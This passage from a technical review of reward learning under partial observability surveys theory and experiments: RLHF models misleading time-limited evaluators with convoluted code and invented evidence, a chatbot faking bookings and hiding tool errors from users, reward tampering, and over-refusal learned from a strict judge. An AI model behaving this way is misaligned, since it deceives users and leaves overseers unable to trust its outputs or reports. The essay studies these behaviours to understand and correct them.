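The solution is to let the learner observe real costs for longer before it relies on the critic. Gözel tested this with proximal policy optimisation, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm whose parameter λ sets this lookahead. The lookahead averages about 10 steps at λ = 0.9 and about 80 at λ = 0.99, while the hidden coordinate's influence lasts about 20. The median cost over five runs was 0.3175 at λ = 0.9 and 0.2338 at λ = 0.99. Giving the agent its last 32 observations changed these costs only slightly, to 0.3165 and 0.2265. Those observations contained enough information to estimate z, but training did not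 make good use of it.

This is one small system, and a different algorithm would lose a different amount. But it shows that a policy can perform much worse than the best policy using the same observations, even when its reward is exactly right.

### When the environment model and the reward are both learned

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) provides a comparison in which the models themselves are learned. Its system, Pinductor, prompts a language model to write a program that simulates an environment, checks how well the program's belief states predict recorded observations, and prompts for revisions. A planner then uses the finished program to choose actions. In the grid-world tasks, the agent sees only a 3 × 3 area, and Pinductor learns from ten recorded trajectories and a few episodes of its own.

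They compare Pinductor with an optimal player that sees the full state and plans perfectly, and with the same kind of planner using correct hand-written models. The last two columns below show the differences between neighbouring results.

| Task | Optimal play | True models | Learned models | Lost to hidden state and planning | Lost to learned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock | 0.780 | 0.748 | 0.357 | 0.032 | 0.391 |
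| Four rooms | 0.639 | 0.379 | 0.433 | 0.260 | −0.054 |
| Lava | 0.727 | 0.564 | 0.594 | 0.163 | −0.030 |
| Block | 0.383 | 0.256 | 0.163 | 0.127 | 0.093 |

In Unlock, where the agent must find a key and open a door, nearly all the loss comes from the learned models. In Four rooms, where it must find a goal in another room, the loss comes from the hidden state and limited planning, and the learned models do slightly better than the true ones.

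Incorrect models can outperform the true ones here because the planner is approximate, so planning with the true models doesn't guarantee the best plan. The planners may also have differed. Six and colleagues tuned a bonus for reducing uncertainty separately for each method, setting it to 1 for Pinductor and 0 for a rival system whose planning stage resembles that of the true-model runs. With 30 evaluation episodes per task, some of the difference in performance could be due to chance.

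The last column can't be read as the effect of a bad reward model, because Pinductor learns the starting states, transitions and observations as well as the rewards, and the Unlock figures alone don't show which of these four components is at fault. Pinductor also learns the rewards from recorded reward values, not from an evaluator's preferences.

In Block, where a gripper stacks numbered blocks, Six and colleagues checked every learned program against all 423,360 combinations of state and action. The reward model was exact in every episode, but in 11 of 30 episodes the transition model was wrong about what happens when the gripper moves past the end of the row, a case that never occurred in the recorded trajectories. Those 11 episodes all earned 0, while the rest earned 0.257 on average, almost the same as the true models earned on the same instances. Errors in the transition model therefore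 caused the entire loss from using learned models in Block.

In Lava, by contrast, the reward model could be wrong without doing much harm. In the true environment, stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward, but some learned programs made lava impossible to enter, which left thousands of entries in the reward model wrong. Stepping towards lava was still never the best action, so these errors did not change which actions the agents chose. Agents with these programs earned 0.457 on average, compared with 0.514 for agents with exact programs, and one of them beat three of the five agents with exact programs.

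To isolate the reward model's contribution, an experimenter would have to replace the learned reward with the true one and keep the environment model and planner fixed. Even then, the measured contribution can depend on other errors in the system. Suppose the valve robot can also open the valve by hand before reporting, which always works and has a known penalty of 0.4. The comparisons so far covered only the two commands, so the fitted value of an open valve is 2.

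| Environment model | Value of an open valve | Gain from opening by hand | Robot opens by hand? | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True (commands work 90%) | True (1) | 0.1 | No | 0 |
| Learned (commands work 70%) | True (1) | 0.3 | No | 0 |
| True (commands work 90%) | Learned (2) | 0.2 | No | 0 |
| Learned (commands work 70%) | Learned (2) | 0.6 | Yes | 0.3 |

The robot loses return only when both the reward and the environment model are wrong, so correcting either one would remove the whole loss. The error in the environment model caused the error in the reward. Comparisons that included opening the valve by hand would have exposed the problem, because no single value for an open valve fits all the comparisons under the learned environment model.

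## Experiments with language models judged on limited evidence

An evaluator can misjudge a language model's work because they lack access to what happened, for example if they read a coding agent's summary but not its log. They can also read a whole program and still miss a bug because they lack the skill or time to find it.

An evaluator may misjudge an output because they can't see all of it or because they lack the competence to judge it. Lang and colleagues wrote their 2024 theory for the first case, since an evaluator who has the complete program knows which trajectory happened. Lang and Forré's feature-based version covers both cases. The equation Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ = J_obs − J also holds in both, because it requires only that the evaluator assign a value to each output. The distinction matters mostly for remedies, since showing the evaluator more can fix a lack of access but may do nothing for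 a lack of competence.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted single faults into correct runs from a simulated support desk and asked a language model with 14 billion parameters to judge the results. Four kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. When the judge saw only the customer's request and the reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind. It can't have been detecting them, because the clean runs contained the same replies. When the judge saw every step but was asked only about the reply, it flagged faulty runs 69 percentage points more often than the clean runs they came from. When told to check each step, it flagged every fault and none of the 100 clean runs. The judge therefore needed both access to the steps and an instruction to check them to separate faulty runs from clean ones without error.

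Giving a reward model more information can also make up for some lack of ability. *ContextRL* (2026) gave reward models increasing amounts of reference information about wrong answers that had previously passed as correct. The models caught more of the errors, and the gap between a 32-billion-parameter model and a 235-billion-parameter one narrowed. In *OSReward* (2026), judges of computer-use agents saw only the last five screenshots of a run. When runs went past 16 steps, the judges' accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.57 and their false-positive rate rose from 0.20 to 0.37, because five screenshots were not enough to confirm that a long task was complete. These experiments tested judges, though, and a policy trained on their verdicts could do better or worse than the error rates suggest.

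### Convincing people who are short of time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with RLHF on two tasks and measured how well people could judge the models' outputs.

| | Question answering | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Pick one of two answers about a long passage and argue for it | Write a Python program for an algorithmic problem |
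| True reward, R* | 1 if the answer is correct | 1 if the program passes every unit test (34 on average) |
| Evaluators | 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students | 10 students with Python experience |
| Time limit | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| What they could use | The whole passage, about 5,000 tokens | Tests they wrote and ran themselves |

These evaluators did not supply the training reward. For question answering, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one fitted to earlier human judgements of similar arguments and a general one fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest unit tests, a rule they chose because people in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts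 was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between evaluators and 0.49 for R*. The experiment therefore tests whether a policy that exploits an imperfect reward will also mislead people who did not supply that reward.

Evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing whether each output came from the model before or after RLHF. An output counted as approved if the evaluator was more than 50% confident in it.

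| Training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. The last column is the false-positive rate, on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

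In the theory's notation, the error rate here is Ē⁺ + Ē⁻, and approval minus correctness is Ē⁺ − Ē⁻. If correctness did not change, the share of outputs that were wrong but approved rose by about 11, 8 and 14 points in the three rows, and the share that were right but rejected changed by about +5, −1 and 0 points. All three trained models therefore meet the definition of deceptive inflation relative to the model before RLHF.

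The evaluators spent at least as long checking the trained model's work as the original's. They used the full three minutes on both versions' answers and slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). In one case, the original model's wrong program was clearly laid out, and the evaluator noticed a missing condition by reading it. The trained model's program passed fewer of the benchmark's tests (33% against 58%), but its logic was so tangled that the evaluator relied on three tests instead of reading the code, and it passed all three. On question answering, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

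What these people lacked was time and skill, since they had the passage and could run the code.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. Their probe did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model, although a similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it. This is some reason to doubt that the "lie detectors" Park and colleagues recommend would work in this setting.

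### Training on the true reward instead

Besides comparing the RLHF policies with the models before RLHF, Wen and colleagues trained a policy for each task in the same way but on the true reward. The question-answering model earned a reward only for correct answers, and the programming model only for programs that passed every test. Evaluators then judged outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions.

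Correctness increased, while human approval rose only slightly on one task and fell on the other. The false-positive rate grew much less than it had under the imperfect rewards. So the training procedure could improve the models, but the earlier rewards did not favour correct work. This comparison isolates J(π_true) − J(π), the last of the three losses in the earlier split of a policy's shortfall. It also shows, as the theory predicts, that the policy with the higher true return can look worse to the evaluator.

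The question-answering half is confounded, however. R* depends only on the chosen answer, so nothing in training encouraged good explanations. Evaluators generally found the explanations unconvincing and often marked "unsure", which counted as not approving. The lower false-positive rate could therefore mean the model had stopped misleading people, or only that it argued badly. An experimenter could separate these possibilities by having a third model write the arguments for both policies' answers.

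The two question-answering rewards also differ in several ways. One is a neural network fitted to finite data, so it has estimation error, while the other is an exact check. Some of the difference in correctness may therefore be unrelated to what any evaluator could see.

The programming half is a cleaner comparison because both rewards run unit tests and differ only in whether they run the two simplest or all of them. The two-test reward covers only part of the program's behaviour, so the policy trained on it did worse because of behaviour the reward did not cover, regardless of what the human evaluators would have noticed. Evaluators also became more confident and better calibrated when they judged programs from the model trained on R*. Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to a direct comparison with optimising the true return, but it involves one 7-billion-parameter model and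 ten evaluators.

### What the reward model could read

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work and found problems in its code. The question-answering reward models scored each argument without the passage it was about. The policy received the passage, but cut to 482 tokens. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as insufficient to settle the question.

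A reward model without access to the passage must give equally plausible arguments the same score, whether they are true or false. A policy that can't find the answer also gains little by looking for it. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code with the general reward model, the learned reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original study. But they also found that the trained policies picked the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

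They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the new model and prompts but went back to the missing and shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the passage therefore greatly improved accuracy, while the new model or prompts were enough to stop the decline.

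We still can't tell from that comparison how much return was lost because the reward model lacked the passage. The policy got the full passage at the same time as the reward model, so the change raised the best return the policy could achieve, J_class, as well as improving its reward. Giving the passage only to the reward model, or only to the policy, would separate these effects.

Wen and colleagues replied that the restrictions were intentional, since real evaluators have limited information too. That is reasonable to study, but their paper presents the setup as a standard RLHF pipeline and doesn't mention the restrictions. I expect most developers would give a reward model the document that the questions are about, so the question-answering result is weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces this behaviour.

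The programming result is better supported. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a 384-token output limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model or repeat either human study. They don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, only that these experiments show how strong it is in practice.

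### The same judge with and without the answers

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) varies the judge's information more directly. In 814 training runs, two small models learned to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" always earned 0.5. The graders included an answer key and a 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, which judged answers with or without seeing the correct one.

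The table gives the true reward on new questions from PopQA, a trivia dataset, on a scale where 100 means every answer is right. The last column is the share of capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama could name before training but refused to name afterwards.

| Grader | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Capitals Llama refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 65.3 | 80.7 | – |
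| Answer key | 71.4 | 83.7 | 2% |
| Judge shown the correct answer | 72.6 | 85.9 | 0% |
| Judge without it, default threshold | 65.5 | 81.7 | 0% |
| Judge without it, strict threshold | 66.9 | 69.0 | 98% |

At the default threshold, showing the judge the correct answer improved one model by 7.1 points and the other by 4.2. The judge had always seen each reply in full, so the problem was its lack of knowledge, which access to a reference solved.

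Without the reference, the judge accepted too many wrong answers at its default threshold, and the models never learned to abstain. Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when trained on the answer key. Yue and Vance raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers, but this caused the opposite problem.

The model's refusals to name capitals are a good example of overjustification. A right answer that the judge rejects has a true return of 1 but scores 0, so the judge underestimates it by 1. "I don't know" has a true return of 0.5 and scores 0.5. Refusing therefore removes the underestimation but lowers the true return by half a point. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the model got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it had not forgotten them.

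In one respect the damage goes beyond the theory, which assumes that training maximises G_obs on every trajectory. Llama's training questions included only twelve correct answers about former states, and the judge rejected eleven. Llama then refused to answer nearly every question in the category, including many whose correct answers its judge would have accepted. To check the cause, Yue and Vance set the verdicts on those twelve answers by hand, using a grader that accepted as many answers overall as the key did. Llama refused 5% of the unseen capitals when the grader accepted all twelve and 90% when it rejected them. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges tended to reject the same answers.

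Wrong answers that a judge accepted mostly did not spread in this way. The models memorised them one question at a time. This need not conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that their trained model misled people about new questions, because a persuasive style works on any question, and answers of a few words leave little room for persuasion. Yue and Vance also found that a preference for the form of an answer carries over. Models trained with a grader that rewarded long answers gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

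The results also show that an answer key isn't always the true reward. On another dataset, NQ-open, the key rejected 37% to 39% of the answers that a more careful audit counted as right, and Llama scored slightly lower after training (59.8) than before (61.1).

### Actions the user cannot see

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment closest to Lang and colleagues' CUDA example. A chatbot based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct tries to book something for a user, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error. The user, played by another language model, sees the chatbot's messages but not the tool call, and gives a thumbs up or down. The researchers repeatedly train the chatbot on this feedback.

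Users tended to respond badly when told of an error. The chatbot learned to report bookings that had never happened, to talk users out of the trip, or to carry on as if it had never called the tool. All of these keep the error out of the conversation, just as the CUDA agent keeps it out of the log. Williams and colleagues attribute the problem partly to partial observability and cite Lang and colleagues. The theory applies directly, because users would understand the error message if they could see it and lack only access to it.

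Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to discourage users from booking instead. For example, it asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in this weather. Such replies are harder to filter out because they might be good advice.

In another of their environments, where users seek support for harmful choices, the chatbot learned to single out vulnerable users even when they made up only 2% of users. It didn't need to do that with bookings, because no user could see the tool call. The experiment has no run trained on the true reward, so it shows that the chatbot became worse during training, but not how far it fell short of the best policy. All users were simulated.

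*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) studies a more extreme case, in which a model tampers with its own reward. According to Williams and colleagues, it tested whether models trained on a carefully constructed sequence of tasks would progress from flattery to tampering, and found that they did so only very rarely. Wen and colleagues class its rewards as deliberately flawed and note that it did not test whether people were misled. An evaluator who can't see the tampering lacks access in the theory's sense. However, because the rewards were designed to be exploited, the results don't show how often tampering would arise in normal training.

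### Measuring what the listener believes

In most of these experiments, researchers infer the evaluator's beliefs from approval or rejection. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, instead estimate them directly. In one of their four tasks, a language model plays a seller who knows five facts about a house and tries to persuade a buyer, played by another model, to view it. A third model reads the conversation and estimates what the buyer now believes about each fact. The "belief misalignment" score is how much the total distance between these beliefs and the truth grows over the conversation, divided by the number of things the seller said.

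In the dialogues, the seller is the buyer's only source of information about the house. Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 of the dialogues were. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements.

The score can improve while overestimation error grows. Suppose a house has a garden but no garage, each would be worth 1 to the buyer, and the buyer starts out thinking each is 50% likely. At first, the buyer correctly estimates the house's value as 1. The seller then truthfully mentions the garden and says nothing about the garage, and the buyer trusts the seller and still thinks a garage is 50% likely. The total distance between the buyer's beliefs and the truth falls from 1 to 0.5, so the score improves, but the buyer now estimates the house's value as 1.5.

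Abdulhai and colleagues also compared released models before and after instruction tuning. In the house task, the score rose from 0.37 to 0.49 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and from 0.20 to 0.67 for the 70-billion-parameter model. In the nutrition task, where the model gives health advice, the score fell from 0.44 to 0.13 for the smaller model and from 0.52 to 0.33 for the larger one. These comparisons don't show what caused the changes, because the models' training differed in many ways besides what evaluators could see.

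Finally, they trained the smaller base model to minimise belief misalignment in the house task. Its misalignment score was 0.11, 78% lower than the instruction-tuned version's 0.49. They report no significant loss of task performance, but the average task reward was about a quarter lower (0.40 compared with 0.53), though both figures varied widely between dialogues. Fine-tuning on filtered dialogues kept the task reward at 0.52 and still lowered the misalignment score to 0.25.

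Whether the lower task reward is a loss depends on whose values define the true return. A seller who wins fewer viewings because buyers know what the house is like may be doing what the developer wants. The training also relied on a scorer that knew the facts about the house, which an evaluator with limited access doesn't know.

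## Correcting for what the evaluator believes

Ordinary training attributes approval of the robot hand video to hovering, even when the evaluators thought they saw a grasp. A developer who knows what the evaluators believed can attribute the approval to grasping instead. Lang and colleagues worked out how much of the true return this correction can recover, and Lang and Forré later tried to make it practical.

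### Fitting the reward model through the belief

In ordinary training, the reward model predicts a choice from the returns it gives to the two trajectories that happened. In belief-aware training, it predicts the choice from the trajectories the evaluator had in mind. It scores each of them, averages the scores using the evaluator's belief B, and puts the difference between the two averages into the sigmoid:

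P_θ(evaluator prefers o₁ to o₂) = σ(β((B·G_θ)(o₁) − (B·G_θ)(o₂))).

Here θ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters and G_θ for the return it assigns to a trajectory. As in ordinary training, the loss is the average of −log P_θ(recorded choice), and gradient descent can minimise it. The developer needs to know B, β and what the evaluator saw in each comparison.

For the robot hand, the reward model now predicts choices about the hand-over-ball video from 0.9 × G_θ(grasp) + 0.1 × G_θ(hover). The comparisons imply that this average is 0.9 higher than the value of a visible miss. The true values, 1 for a grasp and 0 for a hover, fit perfectly, so belief-aware training can learn them. But it isn't guaranteed to, because 0 for a grasp and 9 for a hover fit just as well, and a policy trained on those values would hover.

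### What feedback cannot settle

Lang and colleagues call a return function feedback-compatible if it would produce exactly the same choice probabilities as the true one. They prove that the feedback-compatible functions are those of the form

G̃ = G + G′ + constant, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ.

The kernel of B, ker B, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the evaluator's belief, whatever the evaluator observes. Subtracting 1 from the grasp and adding 9 to the hover is one such change, because 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 9 = 0. The map Γ adds up the rewards of the states along a trajectory, so its image, im Γ, contains every change to the returns that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. The ambiguity consists of the changes that are in both sets, meaning that the evaluator's answers can't reveal them and a per-state reward model can represent them.

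The proof again inverts the sigmoid. If two return functions give the same choice probabilities, their averages under B must have the same differences between observations. These averages can therefore differ only by one constant. Subtracting that constant from the difference between the two return functions leaves a function whose average under B is zero for every observation.

The ambiguity remains even with unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of B. If the evaluator considers five trajectories possible after seeing a log, the feedback fixes one weighted average of their returns and leaves four degrees of freedom. With deterministic observations, ker B therefore contains nonzero changes to the returns unless every trajectory produces different observations. If some trajectories share observations, only limits on what the reward model can represent can remove the ambiguity.

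Unlike potential shaping, changes in the ambiguity can alter which policy is best.

### Why the CUDA example stays ambiguous

A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely. Both are worth 11, so the evaluator values the log at 11. If we add 20 to the value of a success with errors suppressed and subtract 20 from the value of one without, they are worth 31 and −9. Their average is still 11, so none of the evaluator's comparisons change.

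The best policy changes. With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the open attempt is now worth 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × (−4) = −6.5 and the hidden attempt is worth 0.5 × 31 + 0.5 × (−5) = 13, compared with 3.5 and 3 under the true return. Any shift above 0.5 makes hiding errors look better. The comparisons cannot rule out such a shift, although it would be strange to value a success more because the agent had been ready to conceal a failure.

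When a log is silent, the evaluator can't tell a hidden failure from an agent that stopped, so the feedback leaves a second number undetermined. G_obs, the wrong answer that ordinary training learns, is therefore also feedback-compatible here. It gives every trajectory that produces a given log the same value, the evaluator's average for that log. Averaging these equal values returns the same number, so G_obs predicts the evaluator's choices perfectly. Per-state rewards can represent G_obs in the CUDA example, so belief-aware training could also learn G_obs.

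The ambiguity also shows where better observations would help. Lang and colleagues suggest combining judgements of partial observations, which are easy to collect, with judgements of full ones, which are harder to collect. In the CUDA example, comparisons involving two full logs would in principle be enough to determine both free numbers. One log would show an open success and the other an agent that installed the drivers and stopped, both with the commands included.

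### Why the NumPy example does not

In the NumPy example, the only two trajectories that look alike are installing Python then stopping, and installing Python then quietly installing NumPy. The evaluator's feedback on the silent log gives a weighted average of their returns. To work out each return, we need to get one of them from another source.

A per-state reward model provides it. Installing Python adds the same amount to the return whether the agent then stops or fails to install NumPy, so

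G(Python, then stop) = G(nothing) + G(Python, then failed NumPy) − G(failed NumPy without Python).

All three trajectories on the right have unambiguous logs, so comparisons determine their returns up to the usual constant. Those returns determine the return for stopping, and the weighted average then determines the return for a quiet success. If the evaluator assigns probability t = 0.1 to a quiet success, they value the silent log at 0.5 more than the true return for stopping. A quiet success is therefore worth 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 more than stopping, which is correct. This works for any t strictly between 0 and 1. If the evaluator never considers a quiet success, their comparisons give no information about its value.

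The equation also holds in the CUDA example, with the drivers in place of Python, but it doesn't help there because an agent that does nothing leaves the same empty log as one that tries to install CUDA without the drivers and hides the failure.

Lang and colleagues describe a less obvious way that ambiguity can disappear. In their example, two hidden states look identical but tend to last for different lengths of time before something informative happens. The learner can work out the value of each state from these delays, even though the evaluator never sees which one occurred.

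### Four simulated tests

Lang and colleagues ran both kinds of training on the two examples, with r = 1 and a synthetic evaluator. They gave the belief-aware learner the evaluator's exact beliefs. For each setting, all ten runs produced the same policy.

| Setting | Ordinary training | Regret | Belief-aware training | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, p = 0.5, h = 0.5 | Hidden attempt | 0.5 | Hidden attempt | 0.5 |
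| CUDA, p = 0.1, h = 0.9 | Open attempt | 3.5 | Stop after drivers | 0 |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, t = 0.9 | Skip NumPy | 2 | Install quietly | 0 |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, t = 0.1 | Install verbosely | 0.5 | Install quietly | 0 |

Belief-aware training found the best policy in three of the four settings, while ordinary training found it in none. The theory guarantees the two NumPy results, because the feedback in those settings leaves no ambiguity. It doesn't guarantee the CUDA success, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck. In that setting, we could subtract 5 from the return for stopping and add 5/9 to the return for a hidden failure without changing any feedback, since 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 5/9 = 0. Stopping would then be worth −4 and the open attempt −2.5, so the agent would attempt the hopeless installation again.

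The corrected policies can look bad to the evaluator whose values they serve. With t = 0.1, the quiet installation looks worse than both skipping NumPy and installing it verbosely. Stopping after the drivers also looks worse than either kind of CUDA attempt. An evaluator deciding from the logs whether to approve the finished agent would probably prefer the version produced by ordinary training, so the developer would have to persuade them to trust the correction.

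### When the correction makes things worse

Modelling the evaluator's beliefs correctly can also produce a worse policy than ignoring them. Lang and colleagues show this with three actions, a, b and c, where a and b look the same to the evaluator, who considers them equally likely. Suppose a and b are each worth 1 and c is worth 2. Ordinary training gives all three their true values, because the average of a and b equals the value of each, so the policy picks c. But values of 11 for a and −9 for b also average 1, so they fit the feedback too. A belief-aware learner that learned those values would pick a and have a regret of 1.

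Even if a were the worst of the three actions, some function compatible with the feedback would rank it first. The learner's behavior therefore depends on how it chooses among functions that fit the feedback equally well. Lang and colleagues leave the question of how to choose for future work and suggest looking for methods that choose conservatively.

Judging each policy by the worst return compatible with the feedback requires a limit on how large the rewards can be. Without one, any policy in the CUDA example that can produce an ambiguous log could be arbitrarily bad. Among policies that don't randomise, we would then choose the only one that never produces such a log, which is to attempt CUDA openly without the drivers. That policy visibly fails every time, for a return of −5.

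### Random observations and errors in the assumed belief

Ordinary training fails to recover even G_obs when observations are random and the developer doesn't know what the evaluator saw. A belief-aware learner can sometimes do better. Lang and colleagues give an example with two actions, a worth −1 and b worth 2. The evaluator sees the correct label for an action two-thirds of the time and the wrong one otherwise, and starts from even odds before updating by Bayes' rule. The evaluator therefore expects an action labeled "a" to be worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 2 = 0, and one labeled "b" to be worth 1.

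With β = 1, the evaluator prefers a to b in 42.3% of comparisons. Inverting the sigmoid directly gives a difference of 0.31 in b's favour, but the true difference is 3. A developer who knows how often labels are wrong can first work out how often the evaluator would prefer a label "a" to a label "b", which is 26.9%. This corresponds to a difference of 1 between the evaluator's expected returns for the two labels. Because of the evaluator's belief, that is only a third of the difference between the actions' true returns, so multiplying it by 3 recovers the true difference.

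The method fails if the observation probabilities are not distinct enough. For example, if there are three actions and the third's probability of producing each observation is the average of the other two's, comparisons can't determine all three values, even though each action has a different pattern of observations.

So far the developer has known B exactly. Lang and colleagues also prove that, where there is no ambiguity, small errors in B cause only small errors in the inferred return:

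‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q.

Here ρ is the largest allowed error in B, ‖G‖ measures the overall size of the returns, and Q depends on how hard B is to invert. The same bound limits the error in J for every policy, so it also limits regret. The theorem applies only if ρ is small enough, and Q can be large. In the example with two actions, Q is 981, although a sharper result for cases like this one replaces it with 18. The actual error is usually much smaller than the bound. If the developer assumes that the evaluator is 65% confident in each label instead of 66.7%, the inferred difference is 3.33 instead of 3.

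Errors matter most for trajectories the evaluator considers unlikely. In the NumPy example, suppose the true t is 0.1 but the developer assumes 0.2. The learner then infers that a quiet success is worth 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 instead of 5. The quiet policy appears to be worth 0.5 × 2.5 − 0.5 = 0.75, which is less than the verbose policy's 1.5, so the agent clutters the log just as it would after ordinary training. When the true t is 0.1, this happens whenever the developer's estimate is above 0.125. When the true t is 0.9, no overestimate causes the problem.

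### Where the belief would come from

Nobody has a list of the probabilities an evaluator gives to every possible trajectory. If a log has 20 entries and each could have arisen in two ways, there are more than a million possible trajectories. Beliefs also differ between evaluators, and Dandekar and colleagues found, using videos of simulated cars, that they shift with what an evaluator has recently watched. Assuming that evaluators follow Bayes' rule would reduce the work, but the developer would still have to specify what each evaluator initially expected the agent to do.

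The developer also can't learn B from the same comparisons alone, because different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same comparisons. If a silent NumPy log looks 0.5 better than stopping to the evaluator, they might be giving a 10% chance to a success worth 5, or a 50% chance to a success worth 1. Lang and colleagues cite a more general result that we can't learn both what people value and how they choose without further assumptions. They conclude that it would be better to model people's expectations about the features of a trajectory they care about.

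### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré's feature-based model does this. In symbols, each feature k has a value v_k, an actual strength f_k(s) in trajectory s, and a believed strength f̂_k(o) after the evaluator sees o. Then

G(s) = Σ v_k f_k(s), and the evaluator scores o as Σ v_k f̂_k(o),

where both sums run over the features. The developer knows the strengths and uses the evaluator's feedback to find the values.

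With one feature, "holding the ball", this solves the robot hand problem. The video of a hand over the ball has a believed strength of 0.9 and looks 0.9 better than a miss, so holding the ball must be worth 1. Hovering has an actual strength of 0, so its return is 0. Assuming that nothing else about hovering matters removes the earlier ambiguity. If the evaluator also cared about being tricked, we would need a second feature, and a higher value for one feature could again offset a lower value for the other.

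Features help only if they are easier to specify than the return. If the only feature were "goodness", for example, the developer would have to know how good every trajectory was before asking for any feedback.

One of Lang and Forré's worked examples is a developer who wants to generate stories for a child called Alice. They assume that only four features matter to children, and that Alice scores four stories:

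| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Subtracting twice story 2's score from story 4's leaves one unit of non-linear plot, which must be worth 4 − 2 = 2. Story 2 then gives −1 for moral lessons, story 1 gives −2 for rule-breaking, and story 3 gives 1 for scariness. Four scores are therefore enough to predict how much Alice would like any story whose features the developer can measure.

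Prior knowledge can replace some of the data. Without story 3, the feedback would provide no information about scariness. But if the developer knew that the values of scariness and moral lessons were always equal and opposite, they could infer the 1 for scariness from the −1 for moral lessons.

This example needs actual scores because comparisons would determine Alice's scores only up to an additive constant, and here the constant affects the result. If each score were 1 higher, the same calculation would give −3 for rule-breaking, 1 for a non-linear plot, 0 for scariness and 1 for moral lessons, so Alice would appear to like moral lessons. The problem disappears if the strengths add up to the same total for every story and every observation, because adding a constant to all the scores then only adds a constant to all the returns.

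### Learning from an evaluator who misses something

Alice perceived every feature correctly, but the method doesn't require that. In another example, an evaluator judges programs by their vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity, but misses a vulnerability in one of them. If the evaluator never notices a vulnerability in any program, we can't learn from the feedback how to value vulnerabilities, and a return function that rewards them would fit the feedback perfectly.

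Lang and Forré then add one program whose vulnerability the evaluator does notice. Suppose, for illustration, that a valid program is worth 3 and a vulnerability −10. The evaluator gives 3 to the program whose vulnerability they missed and −7 to the one whose vulnerability they noticed. The evaluator believes the programs differ only in the vulnerability, so the developer can infer from the two scores that a vulnerability is worth −10. The developer knows that both programs are vulnerable and can therefore correct the first program's score from 3 to −7.

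The evaluator therefore doesn't have to judge every program correctly. Lang and Forré call a model of the evaluator complete if the feedback leaves no ambiguity in the return. A sufficient condition is that the actual features of every trajectory can be written as a weighted sum of feature lists that the evaluator believed at some point. This condition requires the evaluator to sometimes notice each kind of problem that can occur.

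A developer who can detect the missed vulnerability could point it out to the evaluator, and the ordinary method would then work. Belief modelling is therefore most useful when the developer has a signal that responds to vulnerabilities but can't be used to explain them to a person. Lang and Forré propose using the internal activations of a capable AI model, which might be such a signal.

### Models that cover the evaluator's

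A developer who uses an AI model's activations doesn't know which features the evaluator has in mind. Lang and Forré show that this needn't matter if the developer's model covers the evaluator's. It does so if, for any values the evaluator might have, the developer's model can assign values to its own features that produce the same returns and the same feedback. A covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one, but if it has none, fitting it to the feedback gives the true return.

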